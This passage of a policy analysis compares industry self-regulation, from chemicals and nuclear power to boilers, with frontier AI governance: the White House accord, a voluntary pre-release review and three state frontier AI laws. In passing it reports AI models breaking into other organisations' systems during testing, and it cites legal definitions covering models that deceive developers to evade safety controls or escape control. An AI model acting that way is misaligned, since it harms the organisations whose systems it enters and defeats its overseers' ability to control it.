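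An American law could also bind foreign suppliers in practice, because the United States accounts for about 30% to 40% of the world's purchases of synthetic DNA and they would have to screen to keep those customers. Mehta and Hopkins also warn that a law could entrench the largest suppliers, which can most easily afford to comply. They suggest that a competitive market in screening services would let smaller suppliers buy the checks instead of developing their own.

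### What the theory fails to predict

A DNA law should be easy to pass. Careful suppliers are few and organised, they would gain from a law, national security gives both parties a reason to support it, and two bills have already been written. Neither had become law by early December 2026, and both will expire when this Congress ends in January unless they are enacted first.

Mehta and Hopkins count 18 federal actions on screening since 2022, compared with three between 2006 and 2018, and take this as evidence that there is now an opportunity to pass a law. But their list includes letters, strategies and reports as well as bills, and none of these had imposed a general duty to screen. They also describe obstacles, such as disputes over jurisdiction and how few laws Congress passes. Industry support removes an opponent, but it does not give busy legislators a reason to act this year. Coolidge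 had to summon congressional leaders to the White House to get the aviation law passed.

The Senate passed its version of the 1966 federal car safety law by 76 to 0, and the House passed its version by 371 to 0. Olson's argument suggests that the manufacturers should have won. A handful of them dominated the industry, and General Motors alone could have paid for a campaign against any bill. The beneficiaries were tens of millions of drivers, a latent group in Olson's terms.

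No single crash had caused this. Road deaths had been rising for years, and Nader had published *Unsafe at Any Speed*, an attack on the industry, in November 1965. General Motors then hired private detectives to investigate him, and in March 1966 its president had to apologise before a Senate committee. Wilson's table allows for a determined advocate, but nobody could have used it in 1964 to predict that Nader would appear or that the company would blunder so badly. The explanation depends on hindsight, as the tragedy account of regulation does.

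The theory also leaves out party competition. Melnick describes how President Nixon and Senator Edmund Muskie, a likely rival for the presidency, tried to outdo each other on air pollution in 1970. Nixon proposed binding national air quality standards, and Muskie answered with a bill requiring a 90% cut in emissions from new cars, although neither carmakers nor people with lung disease had become better organised.

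### A few developers, many users and open weights

A safety law for frontier AI would put most of its direct costs on a few companies and spread its benefits over nearly everyone. In Wilson's table this is entrepreneurial politics, the hardest category for supporters of a law. The largest developers also fit Olson's definition of a privileged group, because any one of them can afford its own lobbyists and has enough at stake to use them.

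But developers' interests differ. A company that already tests its models heavily would lose little from a law that made its rivals do the same. The arithmetic of the $3 safety check applies here, provided the law covers the rivals. The export order against Anthropic in June 2026 gives developers another reason to want a statute with published rules.

Open-weight models weaken the argument that a law would protect careful companies from less careful competitors. Their developers publish the weights, so anybody with suitable computers can run and alter a copy, and the best of these models now come largely from China. A foreign DNA supplier needs American buyers and has to ship them a product, but a Chinese laboratory that gives its model away can do without American customers. An American law could reach businesses that host the model in the United States but would struggle to stop people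 downloading it. American developers could end up paying for safety checks that some of their cheapest competitors avoid. This matters less if the main danger comes from the most capable models, which American companies still build.

Thousands of other firms build products on these models. They would benefit from independent testing of the models but suffer if a rule raised prices or took a model off the market. For most of them a frontier safety law is a minor concern, so Olson's theory suggests that they will leave the lobbying to the developers or broad business associations. These firms are more likely to organise against rules on how businesses use AI, which would affect them directly.

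### What the companies have asked for

Anthropic has gone furthest in supporting binding rules. It endorsed California's frontier AI law in 2025, before the governor signed it. In February 2026 it backed a political group that wants transparency requirements for frontier developers and targeted rules against AI-enabled biological weapons and cyberattacks. Such rules would cost Anthropic less than they would cost a company without a safety programme, but they would bind Anthropic too.

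OpenAI has favoured national rules over separate state ones and has sought protection from lawsuits. In April 2026 it supported an Illinois bill to limit developers' liability for catastrophes, including those that killed or seriously injured at least 100 people. A developer would qualify for the limit if it had not caused the harm intentionally or recklessly and had published its safety reports. Anthropic opposed the bill. The bill only partly resembles the nuclear law of 1957, because reactor owners had to obtain a licence and buy insurance, and victims had a fund to claim from. The Illinois bill required much less of developers in return for its protection.

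Meta has focused on electing state politicians friendly to the industry. Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic all signed the White House accord, but it did not commit any of them to support a binding law.

Eleven AI bills cleared committee in Congress in the summer of 2026, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September (Saxena 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). One of them would require developers of advanced AI to disclose information, report incidents and submit to outside audits.

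Campaign money was lopsided at the start of the election year. Leading the Future, a political committee that supports a national AI framework and opposes a patchwork of state laws, said it had raised $125 million in 2025. Its main backers include the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Meta set aside about $65 million for its own committees, mainly for state elections. On the other side, Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, which supports stronger safeguards and hoped to raise $50 million to $75 million in all. These figures are early pledges and receipts, so they do not show what each side had spent by November.

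Leading the Future chose Alex Bores as its first target. Bores, a member of the New York State Assembly who was running for Congress, had sponsored the state's frontier AI law and a bill to require DNA screening. Public First's allies spent money to support him. Large donors may benefit from such spending mainly because other legislators see that they could be targeted for sponsoring similar bills. Nader made legislators afraid to vote against consumers, and Leading the Future's backers can use the same method against a safety bill, with far more money and without having to rouse the public first.

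## Voluntary programmes as a way to avoid a law

An industry that wants to avoid a law can campaign against the politicians who propose one. It can also try to forestall the law by adopting a voluntary programme that deals with part of the hazard, so that legislators see less need to act. The biotechnology companies that chose to follow the NIH guidelines around 1980 probably helped to forestall a law, whether or not they meant to.

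### When it pays to act first

*Self-Regulation and Social Welfare* (2000), by the economists John Maxwell, Thomas Lyon and Steven Hackett, models this behaviour. In the model, people who want a law must spend time and money organising, and they do so only if they expect to gain enough from it. If firms improve enough beforehand, the remaining gain is too small to justify a campaign. Data on toxic emissions gave the model some support. Firms cut their emissions more where conservation groups had more members, which the study used as a measure of the threat of regulation.

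A simplified version of the model looks only at one firm's sums. Let L be what the law would cost the firm and V the cost of voluntary action. Let p be the chance of a law if the firm does nothing and q the chance if it acts. The firm does better by acting whenever

V + q × L < p × L,

which is the same as V < (p − q) × L. So the firm should act if the reduction in the chance of a law, multiplied by the law's cost, is worth more than the voluntary programme costs.

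The table uses illustrative numbers, with a law that would cost the firm 100 and voluntary action that costs 15.

| Situation | Chance if it does nothing | Chance if it acts | Expected cost of doing nothing | Expected cost of acting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate threat | 0.5 | 0.2 | 50 | 15 + 20 = 35 |
| Weak threat | 0.1 | 0 at best | 10 | At least 15 |
| After a disaster | 0.9 | 0.8 | 90 | 15 + 80 = 95 |

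The firm acts voluntarily under a moderate threat of a law but not under a weak one, because even removing a weak threat completely would save it only 10. After a disaster, voluntary action barely changes the chance of a law and no longer pays for itself, so the firm has good reason to stop resisting and try to shape the law. If helping to draft the bill cut the law's cost to the firm from 100 to 70, the firm would be better off even if its support made the law certain, since it would pay 70 instead of an expected 90.

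The calculation changes when a law threatens a whole industry. Suppose five equal firms each spend 15 and together cut the chance of a law from 0.5 to 0.2, so that each contributes 0.06. A firm that drops out saves 15 and raises its own expected cost from the law by only 0.06 × 100 = 6. Each firm would therefore prefer to leave the work to the other four, which is Olson's problem of collective action again. An industry programme needs a way to make its members keep their promises.

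Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett showed that forestalling a law can, under certain conditions, leave everyone better off, because the public gets some improvement and both sides avoid a political fight. But this only works if the public can see how much firms have done. Otherwise, a firm can avoid a law just as well with a programme that changes little in practice.

Firms also adopt voluntary programmes for reasons other than avoiding a law. Innes and Sam (2008) list several that economists have proposed, including avoiding lawsuits, heading off boycotts and drawing fewer inspections. A firm may also hope that its voluntary step will lead to a stricter standard that hurts its rivals more than itself. An industry programme that appears when a law is in prospect may therefore not be an attempt to prevent that law.

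### Responsible Care

The Chemical Manufacturers Association, the American chemical industry's main trade body, created the Responsible Care programme in October 1989, the month of the Phillips explosion. The share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the industry fell from 30% in 1980 to 14% in 1990, according to King and Lenox's 2000 evaluation, *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*. Polls showed that people who lived away from the plants did not distinguish one chemical company from another, so the Bhopal leak had damaged all their reputations.

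Every member of the association had to adopt ten principles and six codes, which together contained more than 100 management practices. The codes covered subjects such as process safety, pollution and emergency planning. They listed the procedures a company should have but set no targets for results. The pollution code, for instance, called for continuing reductions in waste but did not specify an amount. King and Lenox point out that a company could have satisfied it by using less paper in its offices.

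Companies graded their own progress each year, and the chief executive signed the result. The association could expel a member that persistently ignored the codes, but it had never done so when King and Lenox wrote. One of its board members described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". Competition law partly explains the lack of expulsions, because it limits the penalties that rival companies can agree to impose on each other.

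King and Lenox could measure the programme's effect on pollution because of a law. The public register of toxic releases, which the House had approved by a single vote in 1985, covered members and non-members alike. They used reports from 3,606 plants owned by about 1,500 firms between 1987 and 1996. They weighted 246 chemicals by how dangerous they were, so that a pound of arsenic counted as much as 5,000 pounds of isopropyl alcohol. Then they gave each plant a score for each year:

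relative emissions = actual emissions − emissions expected for a plant of that size in that branch of the industry.

A plant with a positive score polluted more than its peers. King and Lenox averaged the scores of each firm's plants, weighted by plant size, and counted a fall in the average over the next year as an improvement.

The firms that joined Responsible Care were larger, better known and more dependent on chemicals than those that did not, so they had the most to lose from the industry's bad reputation. King and Lenox measured how well known the firms were by asking business students which names they recognised. But members also polluted more than other firms of their size and type, which fits the suspicion that some joined to deflect criticism.

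From 1990, members improved more slowly than non-members. When King and Lenox compared each firm only with its own record, this difference was no longer statistically significant, so they were cautious about saying that membership made firms worse. They were more confident that it had not made them better. Toxicity-weighted emissions fell by nearly half across the industry during the study, but non-members sped up their improvement after 1990, while members kept to roughly their earlier pace.

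Firms chose whether to join, which weakens this comparison. If firms that found pollution hard to cut were more likely to join, members would have improved slowly with or without the programme. In *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, Gamper-Rabindran and Finger also criticised the data, because King and Lenox had estimated plant size partly from yearly changes in production, which plants reported inconsistently. A plant whose output had fallen by a fifth might report 0.8, 8 or 80.

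To deal with the choice problem, Gamper-Rabindran and Finger looked for reasons to join that had nothing to do with the plant being studied. For example, local pressure on a company's plant in New Jersey might persuade the company to join, which would also commit its plant in Louisiana. The pressure in New Jersey should not affect pollution in Louisiana in any other way. Comparing plants whose owners had such reasons to join with similar plants whose owners did not should therefore reveal the programme's effect. The method assumes that cleaner technology doesn't spread between a company's plants, which is questionable, although the statistical checks did not contradict it.

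The version published in 2013, which covered 3,278 plants between 1988 and 2001, found that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9% compared with equivalent plants outside the programme. Pollution was falling by about 4% a year across the sample, so membership cancelled out roughly four years of that decline. An earlier draft, with a somewhat different sample and measure, had found no clear average effect, with a plausible range from a 2% reduction to a 12% increase. The gap between the two versions is a reason to treat the 15.9% with care, but neither found the reduction that the code was supposed to bring.

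The results for accidents were much better. *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* (Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, 2013) applied a similar method to 2,963 plants and found that membership cut accidents by more than two-thirds, or about three a year for every 100 plants. Members may have had a stronger shared interest in preventing accidents than in cutting pollution, because an explosion at one company can frighten people living near other companies' plants, while few people notice a small rise in routine emissions. The federal process safety rule was also taking effect during these years, and members may have responded to it faster than smaller firms did.

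*The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic) tested whether outside checks reduced accidents. From 2005 the programme required members to obtain independent certification. The study compared the change in accidents at members' plants with the change at other plants, using 1,136 facilities between 1996 and 2010, and found no statistically significant effect. Members may already have made the easy improvements by 2005. Certifiers may also have little influence, because the companies hire them and they can at most withhold a certificate.

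Responsible Care protected the chemical industry's reputation. Barnett and King found in *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors* that an accident at one chemical firm did more harm to other firms after a major industry crisis, and less harm once the industry had set up its own regulatory body. This protection would be valuable to the companies even if their plants were no safer.

It is harder to establish whether Responsible Care forestalled any law. It did not stop the Clean Air Act Amendments, which Congress passed 13 months later, after the Phillips explosion had made a process safety rule likely. Events after September 2001 are better evidence. In July 2002, a month after the trade association added a security code to Responsible Care, a Senate committee unanimously approved a bill on security at chemical plants. The bill never reached a vote in the full Senate. By 2005 the association was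 asking Congress for a federal law, partly because its members were paying for security while their competitors were not. In 2006 Congress gave the Department of Homeland Security authority to regulate high-risk plants but barred it from requiring any particular security measure. The code may have helped delay the law by a few years, and the industry then helped shape the law.

### The nanomaterials programme

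Nanomaterials are substances engineered at a scale of billionths of a metre, where chemicals can behave differently than usual. By the mid-2000s companies were putting them into sunscreen, coatings and electronics, and regulators knew little about which ones were on the market or what they did in the body. The Toxic Substances Control Act let the EPA demand information from manufacturers, but the agency decided to ask them to provide it voluntarily first.

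The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) opened the Nanoscale Materials Stewardship Program in January 2008. The basic part invited companies to submit what they already knew about their materials. The in-depth part asked them to help develop new safety data, which would cost money. By the end of the year, 29 companies and other organisations had submitted information on 123 materials, and four companies had agreed to join the in-depth part. In its interim report in January 2009, the EPA estimated that the submissions left out about 90% of the nanomaterials likely to be on the market. It concluded from the low number of volunteers that most companies were unwilling to test their materials voluntarily.

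This is the weak-threat case in the simplified model. No disaster had happened, no bill was close to passing, and each company could see that one more submission would hardly affect the EPA's plans. A company that reported a possible hazard might also face questions that competitors that reported nothing would avoid.

The EPA ended the programme in December 2009, proposed a compulsory rule in April 2015 and issued it in January 2017. Companies that make or process nanomaterials must report what the substances are, how much they produce, how people might be exposed, and any health data they already have. The rule exempts most small companies and doesn't require new testing, which was the part of the voluntary programme that had failed most completely.

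The voluntary programme lasted less than two of the nine years between its launch and the rule. Most of the delay came afterwards, while the EPA was writing the rule. The programme's poor results did not satisfy the agency and became an argument for a binding rule.

Britain tried the same approach between 2006 and 2008 and received about a dozen submissions. France made annual reporting compulsory from 2013 and received more than 3,000 declarations in the first year. The French figure exaggerates the difference because it counts importers and distributors as well as makers, sometimes for the same material, but the gap is too large for double counting alone to explain.

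### The nuclear industry's institute

American reactor owners founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in December 1979, nine months after Three Mile Island. They had just seen how one company's failure could hurt all of them, when the Nuclear Regulatory Commission had other companies shut down their reactors of the same make for changes after the accident.

Every company that runs a commercial reactor in the United States belongs to the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). Its teams, which include experienced staff on loan from other plants, inspect each plant about every two years and grade it from 1 to 5. INPO keeps the reports confidential but discusses the grades at a closed meeting of the companies' chief executives, so an executive whose company runs a plant badly has to face the others, whose businesses that plant endangers.

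Embarrassment did not always make companies improve. INPO criticised the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania in private for years, with little result. In March 1987 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission shut the plant down after learning that control room operators had been sleeping on duty. In early 1988, while the plant was still closed, INPO's president sent the owner's board a damning letter, and the company's two most senior executives soon left. INPO's criticism had much more effect once the regulator had shown that it could keep the plant closed.

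King and Lenox report that INPO had twice shown the commission its assessment of a plant. The commission then inspected the plant itself, and in one case ordered a shutdown. INPO rarely needs to do this, because every member knows that it can. The political scientist Joseph Rees, who wrote the standard study of INPO, called the commission the "regulatory gorilla in the closet".

Insurance added a second penalty. In 1980 the owners set up a mutual insurer, now called Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, to cover damage to their plants and the cost of buying replacement electricity. It requires the companies it insures to belong to INPO and considers the institute's grades when it sets premiums, so a poor grade costs a company money even if the regulator never learns of it.

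The industry also had features that few others share. There were only a few dozen operators, and most sold electricity in their own territories at prices set by state regulators, so they could share safety lessons without helping a competitor and could usually recover the cost of improvements from customers.

Reactors became more reliable. Unplanned automatic shutdowns fell from about seven per reactor in 1980 to around one a year by the early 1990s. Rees credits the institute with much of the improvement in safety, but the commission tightened its own requirements over the same period, and nobody can cleanly separate the two effects.

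INPO did not prevent the new regulations that followed Three Mile Island, but it came close to preventing a rule on training. In 1982 Congress told the commission to set requirements for training reactor staff. The commission responded in 1985 with a policy statement that left training largely to INPO, which was already accrediting training programmes. A consumer group sued, and in 1990 a federal appeals court held that Congress had demanded binding requirements. The commission issued a rule in 1993. The industry's programme was probably good, and the commission had treated that as a reason not to write the rule Congress had asked for.

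### A review before release, for companies that want one

The voluntary arrangements for frontier AI began with an offer from the government. *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), an executive order President Trump signed on 2 June, asks agencies to build a classified test of how well AI models can carry out cyberattacks and related tasks. The director of the National Security Agency then decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". A developer may give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, and may work with officials to choose those partners.

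The test deals only with cyber capabilities, so a model that could help someone make a dangerous pathogen would not qualify on that ground. The order also states that its section on frontier models does not authorise a compulsory licence or clearance for releasing a model, so an agency could not rely on the order to make the review mandatory later.

Developers have some commercial reasons to take part. Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026) suggests that cooperation could win the trust of federal agencies, banks and other customers with sensitive data. In the model, that would lower V, and a firm might then volunteer even under a weak threat. But *Voluntary Review Is Not the Same Thing as AI Accountability*, from BBB National Programs, which runs self-regulation schemes for other industries, notes that the order creates no safe harbour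 to shield companies that follow the process from penalties or lawsuits. It also points out that the order does nothing to encourage an independent scheme for the AI industry.

### The accord and its deadlines

The White House accord came four months later, after AI models had broken into other organisations' systems during testing. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) sets out its four commitments. A company should have internal controls that monitor what its models can do, and how well they follow its intentions, during both training and use. The controls must cover cyber, biological and chemical risks. An internal team should check that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems. An outside auditor or evaluator should then assess the controls independently. An independent committee of the board should receive reports from all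 of these people and make sure the company acts on them.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to develop common standards. The accord mentions that its measures might eventually be written into law, but contains no plan for doing so.

The text had no dates. On 3 December the White House task force, which has no power to make rules, met the six companies and agreed some. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, lists them. (SpaceX now appears in place of xAI, which it owns.)

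| Deadline | Steps each company has promised |
|---|---|
| End of December 2026 | Set up its own safety monitoring team, engage an outside auditor, and publish a schedule for building technical controls |
| End of January 2027 | Adopt minimum in-house standards for the controls, and try to convene independent directors to check whether it is keeping to the accord |

These are commitments to hire people, hold meetings and publish plans. Nobody has set a date by which an auditor must finish its work. According to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters report, the White House said only that the companies "will aim to" have their board committees meet in time. The standards due in January are internal, so each company could set its own. All the dates fall before the task force's 120 days end in early February, so the companies will be able to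 point to progress just as it decides what to recommend.

### A first step or a substitute

The companies present the accord as a beginning. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta told reporters that "this is a start", Duball reports. Londoño (2026), in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, a commentary for the libertarian Cato Institute, calls it a positive step towards a standard for self-regulation but says it leaves questions open. Ropes & Gray (2026), a law firm, similarly says that the June order is voluntary in form but creates classified benchmarks and a review process, and is the administration's first direct involvement in evaluating frontier models before release. Officials who have run such tests for a few years would know much better what a law should require.

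History offers some support for this view. In 2010, after the Deepwater Horizon blowout, the Interior Department used its power to adopt standards by reference to make the oil industry's voluntary offshore safety standard compulsory. The standard had been published 17 years earlier. Such a delay is one problem with relying on this route for AI. Another is that no federal agency has clear power to make a frontier AI standard binding.

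On the other reading, the accord exists to avoid a law. President Trump opposes new AI safety legislation and said the companies should police themselves. Duball reports that House Speaker Mike Johnson called the legislative ideas in an earlier House report on AI obsolete and said consensus was elusive. This situation fits the theory in Lyon's *Self-Regulation, Taxation and Public Voluntary Environmental Agreements* (2000) that voluntary agreements with government may be weak tools that governments turn to when political opposition rules out stronger ones. Economists had usually treated such agreements as a cheap and efficient way to avoid clumsy regulation.

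Zuckerberg may sincerely expect more steps, and the accord may still reduce the pressure for them. The model doesn't require bad faith. Several signatories already ran safety teams and outside tests, so the accord required little extra from them, and even a small fall in the chance of a law would have made signing worthwhile.

The accord is better designed than Responsible Care was in 1989. It provides for outside auditors from the start, whereas the chemical companies took about 15 years to make them compulsory. It also has only six signatories, so a company that breaks its word should be easier to spot. But the published accord does not require anyone to release an audit or send it to the government, so the audits mainly inform the companies that commission them. The chemical industry's experience with certification suggests that such audits may change little. Chemical companies seem to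 have made the most progress on accidents, which the public could see. AI companies may similarly work hard to prevent embarrassing break-ins while neglecting dangers that show up only in internal tests.

The accord has less in common with the nuclear institute. Reactor operators rarely competed with each other, while AI companies compete intensely. *AI Companies Can't Regulate Themselves. They Should Regulate Each Other* (Thomas, 2026) gives the example of Anthropic, which had recently dropped a safety guarantee for new models because it saw little sense in binding itself while its competitors raced ahead. No insurer bases an AI company's premiums on its audit results the way the nuclear mutual does for reactor operators. The companies have some reason to fear the government, which forced Anthropic to withdraw two models in June 2026. But a regulator strengthens a voluntary programme when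 companies know what will make it intervene, and nobody could have predicted that order from any published standard.

Missing participants were the main problem with the nanomaterials programme. They are a smaller worry here because the six signatories include the American developers of the most capable models. But Microsoft and Amazon did not sign, and neither did any Chinese laboratory. If cheaper models become dangerous as they improve, the accord will cover less of the danger each year.

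The Atlantic Council's *What could make AI self-regulation work?* (2026) concludes that the accord needs binding enforcement or federal oversight, and the nuclear case suggests the same. Thomas proposes a model from finance, in which the industry writes binding rules under government supervision. American stockbrokers, for example, must generally belong to a private body that can fine or expel them, and the Securities and Exchange Commission must approve most of that body's rules. *Governing AI Without Agencies* also predicts that self-regulation will play a large part, because Congress is slow and recent court decisions have weakened the agencies.

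Such a body would have nearly as much force as the nuclear institute, and its technical rules could change faster than a statute. It would also let the largest developers write rules that their smaller competitors must obey, so the supervising agency would need enough expertise to reject bad rules. Congress would still have to pass a law to create it, because a company can leave a purely private body as soon as the rules become inconvenient.

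## State and local laws, and the demand for one national rule

States can make safety rules binding when Congress does not act, and three have now done so for frontier AI. Sometimes a state turns a private standard into law and other states copy it, which creates something close to a national rule without Congress. In other cases, state laws differ so much that companies ask Congress to replace them with a single rule, and the debate becomes how strong that rule should be.

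### Floors, ceilings and what a company saves

Preemption rests on the Constitution, which makes federal law supreme. Congress can write preemption into a statute, or a court can infer it when nobody could obey both laws at once or when Congress has taken over the whole subject. Courts treat the radiation safety of nuclear reactors as a subject Congress has taken over, so a state may refuse a new plant because it would cost too much, but not because it might leak radiation.

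A federal law can set a floor, which lets states demand more, or a ceiling, which stops them from going further. The accident provisions of the Clean Air Act set a floor, so New Jersey can make chemical plants consider safer technology regardless of what the EPA decides.

Companies usually prefer a ceiling. Let S be what it costs a company to obey every state law, and F what it would cost to obey a proposed federal one. Under a ceiling the company pays F, so it saves money whenever

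F < S.

If a national rule sets only a minimum standard, a company still has to obey state laws, so the rule doesn't lower its compliance costs. The company might support the rule anyway because it would bind careless rivals.

The size of S depends on whether the state laws conflict. If ten states each require a different warning label, a manufacturer has to print ten labels. But if they require accident reports within three to 15 days, depending on the state, a company can comply with all ten laws by reporting to every state within three days. S is then little more than the cost of obeying the strictest state's law, and a national rule saves the company much only if it is weaker than that law or prevents stricter ones later.

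### Boilers

On 20 March 1905 an old boiler exploded at the R. B. Grover shoe factory in Brockton, Massachusetts. It shot up through the building, the wooden floors collapsed, and fire trapped the workers underneath. Fifty-eight people died. In December 1906 another boiler exploded at a shoe factory in Lynn, also in Massachusetts. In 1907 the state legislature set up a Board of Boiler Rules, whose members represented boiler makers, owners, insurers and operators. The board's rules covered how to build a boiler and how to calculate the pressure it could safely hold.

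Ohio adopted similar rules in 1911, which meant that a boiler legal in one state might soon be illegal in the next. That year the American Society of Mechanical Engineers, a private professional body, appointed a committee to write a model code. The committee negotiated with boiler makers, steel companies and insurers, and the society published the code in 1915. Manufacturers sought a uniform rule through the states instead of Congress, and set up the American Uniform Boiler Law Society to persuade state legislatures to adopt the code.

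Even when states shared a code, an inspector in one could reject a boiler that an inspector in another had passed. So in 1919 state officials formed the National Board of Boiler and Pressure Vessel Inspectors, which examines inspectors to a common standard. An inspector commissioned by the board checks the boiler during construction, the maker stamps it, and other states accept the stamp. Almost every state now enforces some part of the code, though not always the same edition.

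Congress never passed a general boiler statute. It had regulated boilers on steamboats since 1838 and on locomotives since 1911, but most lawyers at the time thought that regulating factories was up to the states. In 1918 the Supreme Court struck down a federal child labour law on that ground. The states built the system of boiler regulation partly because Congress could not, so this history does not show that states would do better than Congress where Congress is free to act. Boilers also suited state regulation because an explosion does only local damage.

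### The chemicals law of 2016

The Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976 gave the EPA power to restrict dangerous chemicals. In 1991 a federal appeals court overturned most of the agency's ban on asbestos, partly because the EPA had not shown that the ban was the least burdensome way to control the risk. After that the agency hardly tried to use this power, and by 2016 it had restricted only a handful of the tens of thousands of chemicals already on the market in 1976.

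State legislatures acted without waiting for a stronger federal law. California's legislature voted in 2003 to ban two groups of flame retardants, and Maine and Washington passed laws on chemicals in children's products in 2008. In 2009 the trade association behind Responsible Care, by then renamed the American Chemistry Council, said it would support a stronger federal law. It did so partly because of the state laws, but also because a 2006 European Union regulation had begun to require safety data from manufacturers, and because retailers were dropping ingredients that worried their customers.

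Senator Frank Lautenberg of New Jersey had been introducing bills to strengthen the law since 2005, with little Republican support. In May 2013 he agreed on a compromise with Senator David Vitter, a Republican from Louisiana, but he died less than two weeks later. Several state attorneys general objected that the compromise would override too much state law, and preemption remained one of the hardest issues for the next three years. President Obama signed the final version of the bill on 22 June 2016.

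The EPA got deadlines for evaluating existing chemicals and no longer had to choose the least burdensome restriction. In return, once it has restricted a chemical or found that it poses no unreasonable risk, states generally cannot impose their own restrictions on the same uses. They also cannot adopt new restrictions while the agency is evaluating a high-priority chemical, a pause that can last about three and a half years. But state restrictions adopted before 22 April 2016 survived, and so did California's Proposition 65, a 1986 law that requires warnings about chemicals linked to cancer or birth defects.

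So the states kept most of their existing rules but gave up some of their power to make new ones. They then had to wait a long time for the federal government to do its part. The EPA completed its first ban based on one of the new evaluations in March 2024, when it banned the main form of asbestos still in use.

### The oil spill votes of 1989

Congress made the opposite choice about oil spills. The bill that reached the House floor in November 1989, less than eight months after the Exxon Valdez ran aground, would have overridden state laws on who pays for a spill. States including Alaska, California and Maine made the spiller pay the full cost of cleanup, while the federal bill limited that liability.

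*Environmental disasters as risk regulation catalysts* lists the House votes of 8 November on state spill liability laws. Representative George Miller of California offered an amendment to keep those laws in place. Billy Tauzin of Louisiana tried to remove the part covering cleanups and lost 151 to 270, and the House then adopted the amendment 279 to 143. It also rejected proposals to make victims choose between federal and state law (169 to 251) and to stop states from setting higher liability limits than the federal ones (171 to 252). The Oil Pollution Act that followed in 1990 kept the states' powers over liability.

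Members voted soon after a spill had made the oil industry deeply unpopular, while no comparable disaster preceded the chemicals law. The subject matter also made a difference. Liability laws affect only what a shipowner owes after a spill, so the owner can obey a dozen of them with the same ship. By contrast, a state ban on a chemical can force a manufacturer to change its product.

The Supreme Court limited the states' victory in 2000, when it struck down several of Washington State's tanker rules, including requirements on crew training and speaking English. It held that the 1990 act protected state laws on liability and cleanup, but not state rules on how to run a ship, which older federal statutes already covered.

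### Three state laws on frontier AI

In 2024, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed SB 1047, a bill that would have made AI developers liable for some harms. The bills that followed in 2025 dropped liability and focused on transparency (Carnegie Endowment, 2025). Newsom signed California's frontier AI law that September and presented it as a blueprint for other states, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*.

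New York's legislature had already passed a tougher bill that would have barred the release of models that posed certain risks. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated changes before signing it in December 2025, and the amended version contains no such ban. The law firm Morrison Foerster's summary, *New York Amends the RAISE Act*, reports that the changes also cut the maximum penalties from $10 million and $30 million to $1 million and $3 million. Illinois followed in July 2026 with a law that uses most of the same wording.

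All three laws cover companies that have trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations, but most duties apply to "large" developers, which have annual revenue above $500 million. Only a few companies qualify so far, according to KPMG's *State AI Safety Laws* (2026). New York's law exempts universities doing academic research.

A large developer must publish a framework that explains how it identifies and reduces catastrophic risks, how it protects unreleased model weights from theft, and how it responds to incidents. All three states define catastrophic risk in nearly the same way, as a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, committing a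 cyberattack or serious crime without supervision, or escaping its developer's control.

A company must publish a transparency report with each new model, covering details such as the model's intended uses. In the report, large developers must also summarize their risk assessments and how far outside evaluators took part. They send the state confidential summaries of the risks from using their models internally, normally every three months.

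The table shows where the laws differ.

| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signed | September 2025 | December 2025, amended March 2026 | July 2026 |
| Takes effect | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027; frameworks and audits from 1 January 2028 |
| Deadline for reporting a critical safety incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Deadline if lives are in imminent danger | 24 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours |
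| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| Yearly independent audit | No | No | Yes |
| Protection for whistleblowers | Yes | No | Yes |

The duty to report incidents is weaker than the short deadlines suggest. Under the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), the theft of a model's weights or a loss of control over a model counts as a critical safety incident only if it results in death or injury. A model deceiving its developer to get round safety controls counts without any injury, but only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. California and Illinois use the same categories. OSHA's process safety rule goes further by requiring chemical plants to investigate any incident that could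 reasonably have led to a catastrophic release, even if nothing escaped.

The fines are small relative to the companies' revenue. A first penalty of $1 million is 0.2% of the minimum revenue for a developer to count as "large". Only the attorney general can seek these fines, and none of the three laws creates a new right for injured people to sue.

Still, the laws turn voluntary promises into legal duties, since a large developer that breaks its own framework can face a penalty. The boiler laws also made a voluntary code binding, but the engineers' code was a common standard that no manufacturer could alter alone. Each AI company writes its own framework and can change it at any time, as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. A company can therefore legally weaken a promise it finds inconvenient.

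Illinois goes furthest towards outside checking. Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the auditor must see unredacted documents, have no financial stake in the developer, and receive the same pay whatever it concludes. The developer must publish the report, with redactions, within 30 days of receiving it, which the White House accord does not require. The auditor checks whether the developer has followed the law and its own framework and assesses the developer's internal controls, but doesn't have to judge whether the framework is strict enough.

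The idea of audits came from California, where an earlier version of the bill would have required them from 2030, according to the text in CalMatters' *SB 53* (2025). Legislators removed the requirement before passing the bill, but Illinois revived it a year later with a start date of 2028. States have copied each other's proposals since the boiler laws, without having to accept each other's compromises.

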